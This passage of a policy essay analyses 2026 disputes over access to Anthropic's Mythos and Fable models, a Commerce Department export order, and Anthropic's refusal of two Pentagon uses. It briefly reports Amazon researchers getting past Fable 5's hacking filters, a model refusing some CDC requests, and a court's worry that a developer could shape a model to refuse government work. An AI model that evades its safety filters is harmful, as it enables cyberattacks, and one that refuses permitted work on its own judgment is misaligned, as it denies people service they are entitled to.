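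Some officials whom Anthropic had briefed still could not use the model. Two weeks after the launch, CISA had no access, though some other federal agencies did (Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic briefed the Bank of England but apparently not the European Central Bank, and the European Commission still lacked access on 28 April, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was only about to get access at the start of June. In the United States, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve said that banks of all sizes were worried about access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

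The White House soon had some influence over Anthropic's list, through conversations rather than any published rule. It objected when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). After weeks of talks with the government and others, it extended the project on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The countries were friendly to the United States and included France, India and Japan, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Glenbrook's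 *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

The general public waited nine weeks for a model of roughly this strength, and could get such models only with filters. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but adds filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Later in the year OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that broke into the British AI Security Institute's test network. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

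### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February it published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while a few universities studied how people might misuse it.

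OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its research partners had found that readers often thought the model's text was credible, and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Two researchers from Brown University had already built and published their own model of the same size in August. Staged release therefore gave OpenAI some time to study the dangers, but how much time depended on when others released similar models.

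OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 now looks excessive to many people. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the concern was highly reasonable, since OpenAI did not know what it had built. He argues that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over a much more definite danger, because anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack most of the world's software. The outcome with GPT-2 is weak evidence against caution in general, since OpenAI had to choose before anyone knew how people would use the model, and waiting six or nine months did the public little harm.

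### The case for letting a company refuse

Even if a company may not decide alone to impose a risk, there are good reasons to treat its decision to withhold a model differently. The difference is not obvious, because people who want the model may need it badly, and they have no say in either decision.

Withholding a model is like being stricter than the law requires, because nobody is owed a product that the company thinks too dangerous to sell. But releasing one can endanger people who never dealt with the company.

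Withholding the model also exposes nobody to a new danger. A hospital with a flaw in its software had that flaw before Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic fails to help the hospital if it withholds the model, but it might help someone attack the hospital if it releases it. Most people judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it, and the law usually does too.

Lastly, a company that was too cautious in withholding a model can release it later, but it may never be able to undo a release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people have copies and nobody can collect them all. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, but attackers keep whatever they learned from it before then.

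### The case against

The argument about new danger is weaker when rivals are close to having similar models. Anthropic predicted that other developers, including some less committed to safety, would soon have them. If it was right, people whose software still had flaws by then would face a risk they had not chosen and could have reduced with earlier access to Mythos Preview.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 organisations each need eight weeks with such a model to find and fix their security flaws, and that a rival will release an equally capable model in twelve weeks. If the developer releases its model today, attackers get it too, and all 100 organisations are vulnerable for eight weeks. If it withholds the model from everyone, all 100 are vulnerable for eight weeks, starting twelve weeks from now. If it gives the model to only 20 of them now, those 20 finish before the rival's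 release, and the other 80 are vulnerable for eight weeks after it.

By this measure selective access does best, and the outsiders are no worse off than under a general release. Withholding the model from everyone achieves only delay unless somebody uses the time well, as Anthropic did when it built stronger filters for Fable 5. The real outsiders could do better than the 80 in the example, because many run software that the partners repair. They could also do worse if they are slow to install the repairs, since an attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw it removes.

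Withholding Mythos Preview denied the public its hacking abilities, but also its help with programming and research, for which it was Anthropic's best model. As the earlier break-even example showed, a developer that counts only its own gains and losses can be too cautious for society's good.

Holding a model like this also confers power, because the holder can break into other people's systems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws itself. Its partners' terms forbade attacks, but the partners still had an advantage over competitors who had to wait. A bank that can tell customers it has checked its systems with the best model in the world has a selling point that its smaller rivals lack.

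### Refusing everyone and choosing a few

These arguments apply differently depending on whether a company keeps a model from everyone else or gives it to a few.

| Argument | If nobody outside the company gets the model | If the company picks a few |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is owed a product | Strong | Weaker, because the company is also helping some people against their competitors |
| Refusal creates no new danger | Strong, unless someone steals the model | Weaker, because a partner could misuse or leak it |
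| The company can change its mind | Strong until a rival catches up | Partly true, because it can admit others but cannot undo the first partners' head start |
| Undefended people bear a risk | True of everyone | True of outsiders, less so if the partners share their repairs |
| The public loses benefits | True of all benefits | True of most benefits outside cybersecurity |
| A few gain power | True of the developer | True of the developer and its partners |

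A company that refuses everyone access to a model therefore has a fairly good claim to decide alone, at least for a limited time, because it takes nothing from anyone and treats outsiders equally. Its claim weakens the longer it keeps using the model internally, because it is then reserving the technology for itself more than withholding it.

Choosing a few recipients is harder to defend as a purely private decision, even though it may do more good. The company is deciding whose systems get protected first, much as governments decide who gets vaccines first in an epidemic. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that a governing body should decide who gets access, instead of whichever developer is ahead. Until such a body exists, the post argues, developers should at least follow agreed rules and answer to someone outside the company for their choices.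 Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, raises the related problem that companies have become gatekeepers for a strategically important technology.

Anthropic could fairly reply that no such body existed in April and that creating one would have used up the head start. It promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that an independent organisation might eventually run work like this. Still, it could have improved the process with little delay by publishing its criteria in enough detail for a hospital that was refused access to challenge the decision, and by giving public agencies such as CISA access before giving it to a bank.

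### The order of 12 June 2026

Two months later the American government itself restricted access to Anthropic's models. The British and American governments had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release on 9 June. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company who spoke to Reuters, the American government had also approved the launch. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for foreign users, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. In response to the requirement, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

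Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which an export control expert told Reuters it had never done before. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), using that concern to restrict people of every nationality had no precedent.

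It was also doubtful whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Users send a question over the internet and get an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Officials had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

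Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by foreign military intelligence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, states that he gave no basis for needing the restrictions. The two reports are compatible, because Lutnick named a danger without explaining why these particular models posed it.

The actual trigger seems to have been a discovery by Amazon, one of Anthropic's chosen partners. Its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the researchers had only got the model to find some minor flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit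 one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between these accounts.

The order ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the controls on both models four days later, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards. A customer with employees in Canada had sued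 to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the judge never had to decide whether the order was lawful.

### A public order without public reasons

The government had a better claim than Anthropic to make such a decision because Lutnick serves an elected president, Congress can question him, and a court can cancel his orders. The customer with Canadian employees could at least file a lawsuit, but a hospital that wanted Mythos Preview in April probably had nobody to sue.

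These advantages are worth much less if officials don't give their reasons. The House members who questioned the order wanted to know what evidence Lutnick had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). They needed the answers to judge whether he was right. In April Anthropic had published more than 240 pages about Mythos Preview, including examples of what it could do. Its account was one-sided, but security experts could check some of the flaws and dispute its conclusions.

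The government also needed a stronger justification than Anthropic had, because it was restricting the freedom of a willing seller and willing customers, whereas a company that declines to sell something is using its own freedom. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. Some of them were using it for defence, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to end. The argument from reversibility does support the order, since access returned in less than three weeks and a serious cyberattack might have done lasting damage.

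Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing Amazon's technique on 12 June would have taught attackers how to use it. But Lutnick could have announced the standard he was applying and set a date on which the order would lapse unless he renewed it. Instead, his letter applied "until further notice". He could also have published the evidence once Anthropic had blocked the technique. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warned that private, one-off directives like this leave both industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

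The government's silence also made the order look like revenge. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the order might be a disputed safety measure for which officials used the wrong legal tool. That seems the most likely explanation, but the government should have explained the order itself.

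The government had more right to decide than Anthropic did, but its June order followed a worse procedure than Anthropic's in April. An emergency could excuse that procedure for a few days, but not for 18 days without published evidence, on doubtful legal authority, and after the government had helped to test the model.

By the end of June the government and the companies were choosing users together. Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations to his letter about Mythos 5, and OpenAI told the government which partners would get GPT-5.6. A hospital that wanted either model needed the goodwill of both a company and a government department, and there were still no published criteria for getting access.

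## Refusing a government's uses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, less than four months before the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on how the department could use its model Claude. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the government tried to exclude the company from all federal work.

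### Two limits in a $200 million agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms for military use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

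In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the forbidden uses "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He defined the weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He did not define mass surveillance, but as an example he said that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

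These limits left the military a lot of freedom. The first did not protect foreigners, and the second allowed weapons that were only partly autonomous. In June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed 156 people, according to Amnesty International. He added that such a use would not have crossed either limit.

The limits were also only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude or alter a model once it was running on the department's systems, so it had to trust the department to follow the contract.

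### The demand and the punishment

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that a new deployment would require a clause allowing the department to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered that similar wording be included in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security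 and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

| Date | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some to phase it out |
| 27 February | Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws |
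| Early March | The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went furthest, since it would have barred even a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

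### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were illegal. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a proper chance to respond first. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

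The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had told the lawyers, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

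Katsas's worry has some basis. A developer that can't access a deployed model still trains the next one, and training affects what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nothing in the court record suggests malice. But the department tests each new version before using it, and every other AI supplier could tamper with a model in the same way. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words show it had other threats in mind.

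Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider boycott.

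The government has not acted as if Anthropic were a saboteur. In April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### What the other developers did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". On 5 March, he apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and wrote that OpenAI itself had later called its announcement of the deal confusing. The Pentagon had already chosen models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Axios reported that Anthropic, unlike other model-makers, had refused the "all lawful use" standard.

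Some employees of these companies disagreed with their employers. More than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models (Fortune (2026)), and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### The argument against a private veto

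The government's best argument is about who has the authority to decide how the state uses force. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and courts can stop an illegal programme, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove Amodei for a bad decision about national defence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or put conditions on an important technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

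A ship's crew might face more attacking drones than it can track, when the only system fast enough to respond runs on a model whose contract forbids firing without a human decision. The captain would have to break the contract or risk the ship. If the military used five suppliers, commanders might have to remember five sets of conditions. A company that can forbid the use of its model in one kind of weapon might also try to forbid its use in a war the company disapproves of.

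Most worryingly, Michael stated in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to cross either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would have given its executives a say in particular operations. A fixed rule gives a supplier less power, because the department knows in advance what it is buying and can get another product for the uses the rule forbids.

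Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei wrote that operational decisions belong to the military. "Veto" is therefore too strong a word, because Anthropic stopped the department only from using Claude to carry out a policy, not from pursuing the policy by other means.

### The argument for a seller's refusal

Sellers routinely attach conditions to their products, and the government accepts many of them when it licenses software. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

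Amodei defended the limit on fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current models were not reliable enough for them. This is largely an estimate of risk, and Anthropic is well placed to judge this risk because it knows how Claude fails. But an army may reasonably accept an unreliable weapon if it would otherwise lose a battle, and Anthropic has no authority to decide for the country whether to take that risk. Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance was mainly a political judgment about privacy, on which engineers have no special expertise.

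But Anthropic doesn't need expertise to decline. A printer can refuse to print a leaflet without knowing more about politics than the customer. Anthropic also doesn't need to show that the public agrees, as long as the government can go to another developer.

### When the buyer has few alternatives

In this case the buyer did switch suppliers. By 10 September the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). It expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), and by early that month it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The move took about a month longer than the 180 days the department had allowed. That is a real burden, especially during a war with Iran, but Anthropic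 had offered to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price until the department was ready.

Next time, a refusal might leave the government without a good substitute. Suppose, with invented figures, that each supplier independently has a 30% chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all of them refuse is about 0.2% with five suppliers, 9% with two, and 30% with only one. Real developers' decisions aren't independent, since they hire from the same small group of researchers, many of whom share Anthropic's concerns, and this makes it more likely that they all refuse. Even if several suppliers remain, one may be so far ahead that the others are poor substitutes, as Anthropic briefly was in hacking with Mythos Preview.

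Anthropic and its supporters can't claim both that its limits protect the country and that the government is free to avoid them by changing supplier. If the Pentagon can easily buy the same thing from OpenAI, Anthropic's refusal leaves the decision with the state but protects hardly anyone from surveillance. The company can still avoid taking part in something it thinks is wrong, and its example may persuade others. If the refusal does prevent the surveillance, it is because the state has no other supplier, and then Hegseth's complaint about a veto is much stronger.

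Legislatures have required dominant suppliers, such as railways and telephone companies, to serve all customers on reasonable terms. Congress could impose a similar duty on an AI company with no real competitors. The Defense Production Act already gives the president some power over suppliers, but it is doubtful that it lets him force a company to remove conditions from its product. Hegseth threatened to use the act but didn't, so no court has had to decide.

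### What "lawful" means when Congress has not decided

The Pentagon's position sounds modest because it asked only to do what the law allows. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the department, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

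But the law on both uses has large gaps. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require agencies to get a court order before buying many of the records Amodei described, but the Senate did not take it up. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because, as Constantin notes, it excludes defence.

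Officials also decide what counts as lawful before any court does, sometimes in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls under a secret interpretation of an anti-terrorism law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. A company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had little chance of discovering the problem, let alone objecting to it.

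So the claim that elected officials should decide is weaker here than when Congress has passed a law. Hegseth was asking Anthropic to defer to the executive's judgment on matters that the public's representatives in Congress had not settled. That makes it harder to describe the company's refusal as defiance of the public, though it doesn't transfer the decision to Anthropic, which doesn't represent the public either.

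The lack of legislation from Congress also limits what the executive can do to a company that refuses. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress, although the army needed the steel. Amodei said in a 28 February interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), that he wants Congress to set the limits. That would be better than either side's position in the dispute. If Congress permitted a use after a public debate, Anthropic could still decline to supply Claude for it, but it could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up.

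### Who supports private discretion, and when

When a company releases a risky model, officials are usually the ones who might want a stricter limit, but here Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than the government did. The risk would fall on Americans whose records the government might search, and on soldiers and civilians near an autonomous weapon. Neither side consulted these people before negotiating privately by email and then arguing through the press. Many of the civilians live abroad and can't vote for Congress or the president.

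Both the administration and Anthropic have supported private discretion in some disputes and opposed it in others.

| Question | The administration's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| How much catastrophic risk may developers take? | They should mostly police themselves | The government should be able to block dangerous models |
| What may the military do with Claude? | Anything lawful | Anything lawful except two uses |
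| Who may use Fable 5 and Mythos 5? (June 2026) | No foreigner without a licence | Customers, with Anthropic's own safeguards |

Trump wrote in February that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an "out-of-control" AI company, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives". Seven months later Trump praised the same industry for policing itself. These positions could be consistent under the principle that the state commands its own forces and companies run their own businesses. That principle would justify dropping Anthropic as a supplier, but it would also leave Anthropic free to refuse a contract and keep its other customers, which Hegseth tried to prevent. Lin drew much the same distinction when she found that the government had used its sovereign power and not merely acted as a customer.

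Anthropic's positions are more consistent. A company can ask for a public limit on everyone and still set a stricter one for its own product. But until Congress acts, Anthropic is releasing models at a level of risk that it has chosen for other people, and its right to turn down a customer doesn't justify that.

Critics of the developers have a similar problem. Some who object that nobody elected Sam Altman to accept risks for the public may have supported Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon, though nobody elected Amodei either. They can reply that Altman's decisions expose other people to danger, whereas Amodei only declined to help. Dean Ball's positions are easier to reconcile, since he wants private bodies to govern AI safety and also signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

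A consistent rule would let a company refuse to take part in something but not decide for everyone whether it happens. The government could buy from someone else or ask Congress for a law, but it could not punish the company for refusing. Under this rule, Anthropic's supporters would have to accept that OpenAI may sell the Pentagon what Anthropic won't, unless Congress forbids it, and the administration would have to accept that a company can refuse the military and stay in business.
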